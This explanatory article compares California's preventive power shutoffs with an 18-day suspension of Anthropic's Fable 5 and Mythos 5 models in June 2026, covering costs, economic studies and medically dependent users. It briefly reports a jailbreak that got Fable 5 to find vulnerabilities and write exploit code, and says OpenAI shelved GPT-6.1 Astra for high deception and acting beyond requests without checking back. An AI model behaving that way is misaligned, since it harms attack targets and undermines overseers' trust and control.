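# Suspending a widely used AI service before harm occurs, with evidence from preventive power shutoffs

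## What a preventive suspension is

A preventive suspension is the temporary withdrawal of a working service because continuing it might cause serious harm. The best-documented examples come from electricity. In dry, windy weather a power line can start a wildfire, and since the 2010s utilities in California have sometimes cut power to whole districts until the danger passes. The state officially calls this a Public Safety Power Shutoff, or power shutoff for short.

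Something similar happened to an AI service in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days.

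One case is not much to learn from. The record of power shutoffs is far longer and includes an application that regulators rejected, a decade of rule-making, and one very large shutoff that went badly. Much of it concerns questions that anyone thinking of switching off an AI model would also face, such as how much danger justifies a shutoff and whom to warn. The answers may not carry over, because an AI model differs from a power line in ways that affect nearly all of them.

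### Four conditions, and some cases at the edge

A withdrawal counts as a preventive suspension if it meets four conditions:

1. The service works, and would go on working if nobody intervened.
2. Somebody fears a serious harm from the service, and that harm has not yet occurred on the feared scale.
3. Somebody deliberately withdraws the service.
4. Whoever withdraws it intends to restore it.

The definition includes the words "on the feared scale" because people usually switch off a service only after a small incident, a near miss, or an earlier disaster of the same kind. San Diego's electric utility asked to use shutoffs only after its lines had reportedly started fires that destroyed hundreds of homes, but each shutoff would still have come before the next fire. The fear of harm distinguishes a preventive suspension from planned maintenance, which also takes down a working service on purpose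 and for a limited time, but not because running the service is dangerous.

Some recent events in AI look like suspensions and are not, or not quite.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used chatbots went down together. They were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok. The companies' incident records, compared in Ticong (2026), *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, show that Anthropic and SpaceXAI began reporting problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time. OpenAI followed at 10:43, and all three had restored service by 1:07 p.m. All three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has established a common cause. These were failures rather than suspensions,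 because nobody had chosen to withdraw the services, though a user looking at an error message could not have told the difference.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, makes the same distinction for electricity. Its *Decision Adopting De-Energization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019) separates a deliberate shutoff from an outage caused by a car hitting a pole or an animal touching a live wire. The distinction matters in practice because a company planning a shutoff can warn people first.

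The retirement of GPT-4o is a different sort of near miss. The model worked, and OpenAI took it away on purpose, removing it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company mentioned no danger and no plan to bring the model back to ChatGPT. (It did leave GPT-4o available to software developers through its API, the interface by which other companies' programs call a model.)

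OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when it released GPT-5, and restored it after some paying subscribers objected. That earlier withdrawal was not a suspension, because the operator must intend to restore the service at the time it withdraws it, and OpenAI had not planned to bring GPT-4o back. Of the four conditions, this intention is the hardest for an outsider to check. The best evidence for it is probably a public statement of what would have to happen before the service returns.

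OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra to prevent harm before it occurred, but the model was not yet in service. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. No customer had used Astra, so no customer's work stopped, and all that was lost was whatever good the model might have done. A utility that decides not to build a line through a dry canyon is in the same position, and its decision is much easier than that of a utility whose line already serves a town.

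Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 comes closest to a preventive suspension of a widely used AI service. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT throughout the country. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, report the authority's findings that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, that it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. ChatGPT was working at the time, and the order was temporary, pending an investigation. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, the authority would lift the limitation if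 OpenAI adopted the required measures by 30 April.

The Italian order stopped a continuing breach of the law more than it prevented a future disaster. By the Garante's own findings, most of what it objected to was already happening in every conversation, and a leak of users' chats had already occurred. Only the finding about children looks much like prevention. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a country loses an AI service overnight, but it is little help in deciding how to judge a danger that has not yet arrived.

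### How a power line starts a fire

Most rural power lines are bare wires on poles. Engineers design them to withstand winds up to a certain strength, called the design basis. In stronger wind, a pole may topple, or a wire may snap or swing into a branch. If the wire is live, electricity arcs at the point of contact and throws off sparks and hot metal. CPUC's *De-energizing* describes the regulator's greatest concern, that Santa Ana winds (the strong, dry winds of southern California) will exceed the design basis and bring live lines down on very dry brush.

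According to the CPUC, electrical equipment has historically caused less than 10% of California's reported wildfires, but power lines account for roughly half of the most destructive ones in the state's history. This is partly because lines tend to fail in high winds, which also spread the fire.

According to CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan*, Santa Ana winds caused the overhead lines of San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) to ignite three fires around San Diego in October 2007. Two of them, the Witch and Guejito fires, merged, killed two people, and burned 197,990 acres and 1,624 buildings, 440 of them homes. The third, the Rice Fire, burned 9,000 acres and another 240 homes.

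In a preventive power shutoff, a utility turns off the power before strong winds arrive and restores it after they pass. The wind may still knock down a pole, but a wire without current won't ignite the dry grass it lands on. Shutoffs don't prevent fires started by lightning, arson or campfires, and they create other dangers. They may stop home medical devices, street lights, telephone networks and the pumps that supply water to firefighters. A shutoff can therefore make it harder to fight a fire that starts some other way, which is one reason California took ten years to settle on rules for shutoffs.

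### How California came to allow shutoffs

SDG&E applied for permission to shut off power on 22 December 2008, according to CPUC's *Procedural Background and Chronology*, and the telephone company AT&T was among those who protested. SDG&E planned to cut power when five weather conditions held at once, based on measures such as wind speed, humidity and the moisture in sticks and twigs. The plan covered 60,000 homes and businesses, according to Electricity Forum's *San Diego utility pushes rural shut-off plan*.

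The commission rejected SDG&E's shutoff plan on 10 September 2009. In the legal conclusions in CPUC's *Assignment of the Proceeding*, it found that SDG&E had not shown that the plan would reduce the number of wildfires, or that its benefits outweighed the costs, burdens and risks for the people who lost power. It told the company to work with its critics on a fire-prevention programme based on a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Within a month, SDG&E was contacting those critics to revive the shutoff plan.

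In the same decision, however, the commission concluded that SDG&E already had authority under state law to shut off power in an emergency when safety required it. Oddly, this meant SDG&E could still cut power without a published plan, even though it had failed to justify a plan with defined triggers.

Disability Rights Advocates, a legal organisation for people with disabilities, petitioned the commission to close part of that gap, and in April 2012 it won. CPUC's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* required SDG&E to give notice and reduce the effects of a shutoff wherever feasible, and to report each shutoff to the commission within 12 hours. These rules applied only to SDG&E, although the state's two largest utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in the north and Southern California Edison in the south, also cut power to prevent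 fires in the following years.

Five of the fires in 2017 ranked among the 20 most destructive in the state's history to reach built-up areas. In July 2018 the commission extended the San Diego rules to every investor-owned electric utility in California and tightened them. Utilities now had to meet local communities before starting to use shutoffs in an area, as YubaNet reported at the time. They also had to file a report within ten business days of each event, even if they had warned people and then left the power on. The commission issued further guidelines on notice on 30 May 2019.

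Those guidelines were four months old when PG&E carried out the shutoff that made the practice notorious.

### October 2019

The dates and figures come from CPUC (2019), in a press release issued while the matter was still hot.

- **Week of 7 October:** PG&E cuts power to more than 700,000 customers in northern California. A customer here is an account, often a whole household or business, and the commission estimates that the shutoff affects 2 million people. It is the largest in the state's history.
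- **14 October:** The commission's president, Marybel Batjer, orders PG&E to take immediate corrective action in seven areas. One aim is to restore power in under 12 hours in future; another is to make shutoffs smaller.
- **17 October:** PG&E's response is due.
- **18 October:** The commission calls PG&E's top executives to an emergency meeting in San Francisco.

Batjer called the episode "an unacceptable situation that should never be repeated". Batjer objected to its size and to how PG&E had carried it out, especially how it communicated with the public and local officials, but did not say that PG&E had been wrong to fear a fire.

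### June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and offered it to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic provided it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive computer security work.

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic receives a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It disables both models for every customer. Its other models stay on.
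- **26 June:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 is back for users worldwide.

The 18 days usually cited, as in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, run from the order to the lifting of the controls, but users waited one day longer.

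The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. How dangerous this was is disputed. During the suspension, Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier to stop the technique. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful.

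In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic agreed to comply but called the order a misunderstanding and rejected the idea that one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Because the June 2026 suspension was forced, it provides no evidence about when an AI company would choose to switch off its own model, or how well it would do so with time to prepare. Much of the public detail also comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small.

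In California, PG&E itself decided to cut the power, and the regulator objected to how much it cut and how badly it managed the shutoff.

The June case easily meets the first three conditions. The models worked, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The withdrawal was deliberate, even if Anthropic switched off far more than the order required, much as OpenAI had done in Italy. Intent to restore is less clear, because the government gave the order and Anthropic carried it out. Anthropic promised from the first evening to bring the models back as soon as it could. In its statement, it mentioned no end date from the government and no condition for lifting the order, and said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The first visible sign that the government was willing to see the models return was its partial approval on 26 June, two weeks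 later. It still seems right to count the case as a suspension, though an outsider could not have been sure on 12 June.

### Where the comparison with electricity may break down

A utility can measure the danger. SDG&E's 2008 plan already relied on instrument readings, and the company has since added local wind forecasts good enough to let it cut power to smaller and smaller areas. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure the danger from an AI model. After the June suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but unlike wind gauge readings, the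 scores could vary from one expert to another.

Jailbreaks also differ from wind damage because people deliberately look for them, and those who find one route blocked will try others. Announcing that a model has a serious weakness may lead more people to look, whereas a utility's forecast does not affect the wind.

Users of a suspended AI service can often switch to a substitute. Someone who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could turn to an older Claude model or a competitor that evening, whereas a household that loses power has to go without unless it owns a generator or a battery. This should make an AI suspension less disruptive than a power shutoff. It may also make it less effective, since attackers can switch models as easily as honest users can. Substitutes are not always available, however. On 3 September three of the main ones had problems at the same time, and Ticong points out that software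 built on one company's model will not switch to another automatically unless engineers have prepared for it in advance.

Finally, a utility that cuts the power because of a windstorm can expect calmer weather within days, but an AI model's weaknesses do not pass on their own. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, so if the possibility of one were enough to justify a suspension, the justification would never lapse. The June suspension ended because people decided to end it, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or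 the company fell short of these commitments.

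## What a suspension costs

When a service stops, its users lose what they would have done with it, minus what they can still do another way. Economists have long estimated the monetary value of that loss for electricity. They have been able to study it for AI only since 2023, mostly through natural experiments: Italy's block on ChatGPT, a series of outages, and the suspension of June 2026.

### The price of electricity that never arrives

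The usual measure of what a power shutoff costs is the value of lost load, the loss to customers for each unit of electricity they wanted but did not get. It is far higher than the price of the electricity. A café that loses power for a day saves a few dollars on its bill but loses the day's takings and the food in its fridge.

*Economic Consequences of Wildfire Adaptation* (Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk, 2023) compares the two main ways to estimate the cost of a power outage. One is to survey customers about what outages of various lengths would cost them. The other is to model a whole regional economy and trace losses through suppliers and trade. Surveys are common, but they tend to suit long outages over large areas badly, because respondents probably imagine losing power for an evening while nearby shops stay open. California's shutoffs in October 2019 were both long and large.

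During the October shutoff, Michael Wara, a climate and energy policy specialist at Stanford University, estimated its cost with the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator, a tool built on such surveys. *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say* gives Wara's results as $65 million for households alone and $2.5 billion with small commercial and industrial customers added, so about 97% of the larger figure comes from small businesses. Wara left out large businesses because the blacked-out areas were mostly suburban or rural, and steep. KQED's *Economic Cost of Power Shutoffs Could Run Into Billions of Dollars* (2019) gave the expert range as $65 million to $2.5 billion. Both ends match Wara's figures for the two groups of customers, so the wide range doesn't necessarily mean that experts disagreed.

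Catherine Wolfram, an economist at Berkeley, estimated that the PG&E blackouts cost about $1 billion, based on roughly 100,000 megawatt-hours of lost power, according to ExpertFile's *Economic cost of PG&E blackouts estimated at $1 billion*. That is $10 per kilowatt-hour, dozens of times what a Californian household pays. The Manhattan Institute (2020), a think tank critical of the shutoffs, put the cost of 9–12 October at between $846.9 million and $1.69 billion. It explained elsewhere that it also used the economic value of electricity and counted 750,000 affected customers. The average cost per customer was therefore between about $1,100 and $2,300, with small flats and supermarkets each counted as one customer.

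Excluding the households-only figure, these estimates range from about $850 million to $2.5 billion. That threefold range is reasonable for a loss that can't be measured directly. Much of the gap probably comes from business losses, which are hard to estimate. A customer who finds the hardware shop closed on Thursday may buy the same paint on Monday, so an estimate that counts all of Thursday's sales as lost will be too high. An estimate based on surveys about short outages may be too low.

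Horing and colleagues used the second method, modelling each county's economy and the effect of the electricity that customers lost to shutoffs between September and December 2019. The worst-hit counties lost up to 10% of their usual power for the season. Household welfare, the model's measure of well-being, fell by as much as 1% in Nevada County and by around 0.5% in several others. These figures leave out the benefit of any fires avoided. The damage came mainly through businesses because, in the model, electricity makes up less than 1% of the inputs to housing but 10–35% of the inputs to everything else in most counties.

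This approach also ignores how the loss is spread over time. The model uses only the share of the season's electricity that was lost, so it treats a county that lost 4% of its power in a five-day blackout the same as one that used 4% less every day until the new year, even though residents would experience the two very differently.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

In April 2023, Italy blocked a chatbot that remained available in neighbouring countries, creating conditions close to a planned experiment. Three papers use public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries before and after the block began.

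*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was the first study to appear and had the most dramatic result. It followed just over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about 50% over the first two working days of the suspension, then recovered. But releases are rare (about 2.4% of users made one on a typical day), three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation were unaffected.

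The same paper found that people looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. The paper suggests that programmers may have produced less because they were busy regaining access to ChatGPT. A VPN helps only if the service is still available in another country, so it would not have worked in June 2026, when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere.

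A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with a bigger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). But less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT gave a lot of wrong answers about code in early 2023, and beginners couldn't spot them.

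Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) thought four days too short to judge a process that includes design, coding, testing and feedback, so in *Beyond Code* they tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Beginners' productivity suffered most, the reverse of the 2024 result.

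It is hard to say which paper is right about beginners. The papers use different measures, comparison countries and periods, and the shorter period falls in the week before Easter. Their findings on the overall loss are easier to reconcile, since the loss could be very small over a few days and perhaps 6% over a month. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code, kept working in Italy throughout, so even the 6% loss occurred while a decent alternative was available.

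The block affected financial analysts as well as programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### Learning from outages

An outage is a worse natural experiment than a block in one respect, because it usually lasts only hours. But outages happen often, and nobody plans them around the users.

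*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on the service. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news, as one would expect if traders were using ChatGPT to read announcements. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports similar drops among small private investors, of 5.6% in trading volume and 6.3% in the number of trades.

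Although these figures are good evidence that traders rely on AI, they are poor evidence of what an outage costs, because a trade delayed until the afternoon may cost nothing and some trades are better not made. Cheng also told Lee that fears of one outage shutting down the market are unwarranted, since the big institutions have several AI tools.

The Italian studies and Cheng's outages also date from when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Programmers then typically pasted a question into a chat window and copied the answer back, and they could still write the code by hand if the chat window was unavailable. Many programmers now hand the whole job to an AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which came out in 2025 and signs the changes it helps to make. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million signed changes from 185,517 people in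 13 months, in public projects alone. The 2023 results are best read as measuring a much lighter reliance on AI.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a more recent register of 5,868 outages at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026, shows that outages are common. In about one hour in seven, at least one of 17 AI companies had a fault that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day.

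Wu then looked at people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records both the release of a new program and the trades it goes on to make, so Wu could separate building software from running it. After an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program, compared with normal, was:

- 0.67 on the day of the outage
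- 0.82 on the next day
- 0.66 on the day after that
- 1.23 on the third day after the outage, apparently as delayed work came through (though this rise could be chance)

The shortfall over all four days was about 15%, so some of the work was only delayed. That estimate is only just statistically significant. Wu couldn't see who was using AI, but the same people's non-trading programs showed no comparable dip, which makes a coincidence less likely.

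Programs that were already running were barely affected. Arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between markets, ran at 0.99 of their normal rate while AI services were down. Arbitrage programs have to decide in milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to answer, so they can't rely on one while running, though their developers may have needed AI to write them. But a customer-support product that sends every question to a model will stop working as soon as the model does.

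### Losses and complaints in June 2026

The June suspension has produced one careful measurement and a good deal of anger.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 during the three days it was available with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

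Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability, but the difference barely showed in developers' work. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.4 to 4.3 points. Developers in the first group opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. After it returned, only 26.9% of their pull requests mentioned Fable 5.

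This evidence has limits. In a sample that Hua checked, the developer who proposed a change also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge mostly shows that developers were satisfied with their own work. More than 90% of pull requests were merged even before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Three days is also too short for anyone to become dependent on a model. Hua explains the result by suggesting that developers mostly hand over jobs that the older model could already do. That seems plausible, and it would mean that losing the top model does little harm to a lot of everyday work.

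Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that two days into the suspension, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, sent a letter asking the US government to lift the order. They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created uncertainty in the market. The article gives no figure for losses, either from the letter or from the customers Bloomberg Government interviewed.

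The complaint still has some merit. Anthropic had just opened the Mythos models to more than 150 organisations, and Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses and test their defences. Those users lost a model with fewer safeguards, which an ordinary model may not replace. A software flaw that goes unfound for two extra weeks does no harm unless an attacker finds it first, but then it may do a great deal. Hua's study of pull requests provides no evidence about this risk.

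Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that substantial harm to ordinary businesses was unlikely, because the models were so new that most companies had not yet built them into anything important. IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing companies that lost a tool for development and security work overnight. Both firms sell advice on this sort of risk. Forrester's view fits better with Hua's numbers and with a launch only three days old. Forrester also warns that its judgment might not hold for a model suspended after a year in use.

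### A rough formula

The cost of suspending an AI service is approximately:

**users × days × (value of the service − value of the fallback) + switching costs**

Both values are per user per day, and the fallback is whatever users move to during the suspension. Suppose a million people use a model that is worth $4 a day to each of them, and the best fallback is worth $3. A ten-day suspension then costs 1,000,000 × 10 × $1, or $10 million, before switching costs. With no fallback, it costs $40 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the cost depends on the fallback. For a household with no fallback for its electricity, the formula gives the value of lost load.

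In June 2026, the fallback was unusually good. Anthropic's other models stayed on, and the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable ones, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* points out. Hua's result is in effect an estimate that the difference in the brackets was close to zero for one group of programmers.

The switching cost in the formula can decide what people do in a short suspension. Suppose setting up the fallback takes $5 worth of each user's time. In a one-day suspension, someone who switches loses $6 ($5 of time, plus the $1 by which the fallback is worse), while someone who waits loses $4. Sensible users wait, and the suspension costs $4 million, the same as if there were no fallback. If the suspension lasts two days or more, users lose less by switching, and the ten-day suspension costs $15 million.

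All of that assumes users know how long the suspension will last, but on 12 June they had no end date. A user who expected service back the next morning, and kept expecting this each day for ten days, would have lost $40.

The $4 is the hardest number to estimate. The subscription price is only a minimum for what the service is worth to subscribers, since people don't keep paying for something they value less than its price, and some users value it much more. The electricity estimates suggest that the gap between price and value can be large.

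### What the average hides

The formula gives every day the same cost, but real losses are uneven. A fridge keeps food cold for some hours after the power goes out, and then most of the food spoils at about the same time. A small business can absorb a one-day closure more easily than a week-long one. Some costs continue after the power returns because people prepare for the next shutoff. Wolfram told ABC7 News, in *Blackouts may cost state $2.6 billion, I-Team investigates*, that if a business in California has to buy a backup generator, "it's basically like a tax".

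For AI, the losses may start high, shrink as people find workarounds and catch up, and then slowly build again. The dip in Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper was over in two days, and Wu's programmers seem to have made up part of their delay on the third day. Over four weeks, Bonabi and colleagues found a loss of learning that would go unnoticed in an afternoon. This pattern is a guess, because it combines studies of different people using different tools in different years.

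An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. The $10 million in the example could come from a million people each losing $1 a day, or from 10,000 people each losing $100 a day while the other 990,000 lose nothing. Some of those 10,000 could be dependent users with no substitute, so a suspension with a low average cost may still be ruinous for a few people.

A suspension also affects people who have never heard of the model. Many businesses are downstream providers, whose own products run on another company's AI, and a single account with Anthropic might serve thousands of their customers. Counting accounts will therefore miss most of the people affected. A company can also be exposed through several suppliers without knowing it. George Gerchow, an adviser at IANS, describes five or six software suppliers that all depend on the same model, so one suspension affects all of them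 at once. According to IANS, most organisations have not identified where they have such dependencies.

No dollar figure exists for this spillover in June, and it may have been small if Forrester is right that few products used the new models. Spillover has been large in other disasters. Horing and colleagues cite a study of California's 2018 wildfires in which indirect losses, such as those passed along supply chains, were most of the economic damage.

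Even if a downstream provider has a second model ready, its product may behave differently on that model, as Forrester notes. The second model also needs enough capacity for the added users. Excess demand caused 19% of the developer outages in Wu's register that have a stated cause. If every user of a large suspended model switches to the same substitute on the same evening, the $3 fallback could be worth much less than $3.

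## People who cannot easily do without the service

The people whom an average cost hides are mostly dependent users, meaning people or organisations that suffer serious harm if a service stops and have no quick substitute. How dependent somebody is comes down to four things:

1. how bad the loss is
2. how soon the harm begins
3. whether the user can get a substitute in time
4. whether the operator knows that the user is dependent

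The operator's knowledge is on the list because help can only reach people the operator can find.

Some people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult, rely at home on an oxygen concentrator, a machine that draws oxygen from the air. Losing it could be fatal, and the harm comes fast. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a concentrator's battery often lasts three to four hours, while the median shutoff in its California data lasted 86 hours. The substitutes are a generator, a bigger battery or a bed somewhere with power, and few people can arrange any of them in an evening. The utility may know who these customers are, because California has a register of them, although it began as a discount scheme.

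### The Medical Baseline register

State law requires utilities to sell extra gas and electricity at their lowest rate to customers with certain medical needs, which a medical professional must certify. Those eligible include people who rely on life-support equipment, people with multiple sclerosis or a compromised immune system, and people who are paraplegic or quadriplegic, according to CPUC's *Medical Baseline*. Medical Baseline customers also get extra warning of a power shutoff, which may include more phone calls and a ring at the doorbell, according to PG&E (2022). Utilities therefore use this discount program to identify the people a shutoff endangers most.

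The register misses many eligible customers. A draft of CPUC's *Resolution E-5169* (2021) reports that 464,737 of 16,984,436 customers at four utilities, or 2.7%, were enrolled. It also cites a PG&E study in which two-thirds of eligible customers had not heard of the programme. If that holds across the state, at most a third of eligible customers are enrolled, and a full register would have at least 1.4 million names.

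Nobody knew the true figure, and the utilities and their critics disagreed about enrolment targets. The Center for Accessible Technology, a disability organisation, wanted enrolment to grow by 10% a year. PG&E opposed any numerical target, arguing that nobody knew how many people were eligible and interested. The draft resolution instead applied SDG&E's lower goals, which rose from 7% to 9% a year, to all the electric utilities. PG&E had meanwhile built a statistical model to identify customers who probably qualified but had not enrolled.

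The problem also exists outside California. In a New York City survey, *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, only 40% of respondents who lived with somebody dependent on electrical medical equipment said that person had registered with a utility for warnings. That is just 25 people, but the result is consistent with the evidence from California. Households with such a member were also more likely to have a low income.

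### What shutoffs do to health

Ordinary blackouts are known to endanger people who depend on medical equipment. People with home medical devices accounted for about one in five hospital admissions in the day after the 2003 New York blackout, according to *Grid development for energy justice and a just transition*. *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health*, a research review, describes patients going to hospital for oxygen because their concentrators had stopped, and one emergency department where 27 people were waiting for dialysis at once during Superstorm Sandy.

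A power shutoff might do less damage, because people get some warning. Nobody had checked this against hospital records until Wilner and colleagues published their study in October 2026. For each emergency visit or unplanned admission among Californian adults from 2013 to 2019, they compared the day of the visit with the other days in that month that fell on the same weekday, so each patient served as their own control. If shutoffs do no harm, they should be no more common on the days when people went to hospital than on the comparison days.

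On days when a shutoff cut power to more than 593 customers in a zip code, the odds of a visit for any respiratory problem were 6% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). The odds of a COPD visit were 29% higher (15% to 44%), and 37% higher when there was also moderate wildfire smoke. Wilner and colleagues found no increase in visits for heart disease or psychiatric problems, and none after smaller shutoffs.

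Longer shutoffs were no worse than shorter ones, but batteries running out could still explain why people ended up in hospital. Nearly every shutoff lasted more than eight hours, so a four-hour battery would have failed in almost all of them, and the extra days may have made little difference.

The absolute numbers are fairly small. The data contain 965 COPD visits on shutoff days over the seven years. If the 29% increase applied to all of them, about 217 would not have happened without the shutoffs. These figures leave out anyone under 20 and anyone who died at home, which is a serious gap because the most dependent people may never reach a hospital.

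*The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a national study of older Americans, linked even one-hour outages to more hospital stays. Yet after an outage, counties where many people used medical equipment at home had lower hospitalisation rates than counties where few did, contrary to what the researchers expected. Perhaps people who know they depend on electricity prepare for losing it. The New York survey is consistent with this explanation: 70% of households with an equipment-dependent member were prepared for an outage, compared with 56% of other households, though the gap could be due to chance.

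Poorer districts lose power more often, and one study cited in *Recurrent power outages and the mental health burden of grid reliability* found that areas with a large minority population were more than four times as likely to have a blackout. These findings concern ordinary outages, which are partly due to old equipment. Utilities order preventive shutoffs where wind and dry brush raise the risk of fire, so shutoffs may not affect the same areas disproportionately. Inequality in a shutoff probably depends more on who can afford a generator or a hotel.

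### Batteries, resource centres and doorbells

PG&E's remedies are the best documented. The company says that it and local charities gave out more than 10,700 portable batteries in 2020 and 2021. Offshore Source reported that PG&E at one stage identified about 10,500 customers who might qualify. Customers had to have a limited income, live in a district with a high fire threat, be on the Medical Baseline register and rely on electrical equipment to stay alive. The charities contacted each customer, matched a battery to the medical device, delivered it and set it up.

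PG&E's *Portable Battery Program* now also requires applicants to have been through a shutoff since 2024, or through three outages on a line with extra-sensitive safety settings. This steers batteries towards the places that lose power most, but people facing their first shutoff have to get through it without a battery from the programme. According to PG&E's website, the programme has reached capacity for 2026 and is no longer taking applications.

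During a shutoff, PG&E opens community resource centres where people can charge devices and pick up water and snacks. If there is a queue, medical devices are charged first. The centres suit people who are well enough to travel, and others can get hotel vouchers through a telephone referral service.

Evidence of how much help PG&E provided is much easier to find than evidence of whether it worked. One exception is a correction in PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026). PG&E had counted three customers in a January 2025 shutoff as protected by backup power, then removed them because the generators had started only after a long outage. It removed two of five in June for the same reason. These numbers are tiny, but a generator that starts late may not help someone whose battery lasts four hours. According to the same report, a state programme to fund microgrids (small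 local power networks) for vulnerable communities had yet to produce one that was running.

### People who lost a chatbot

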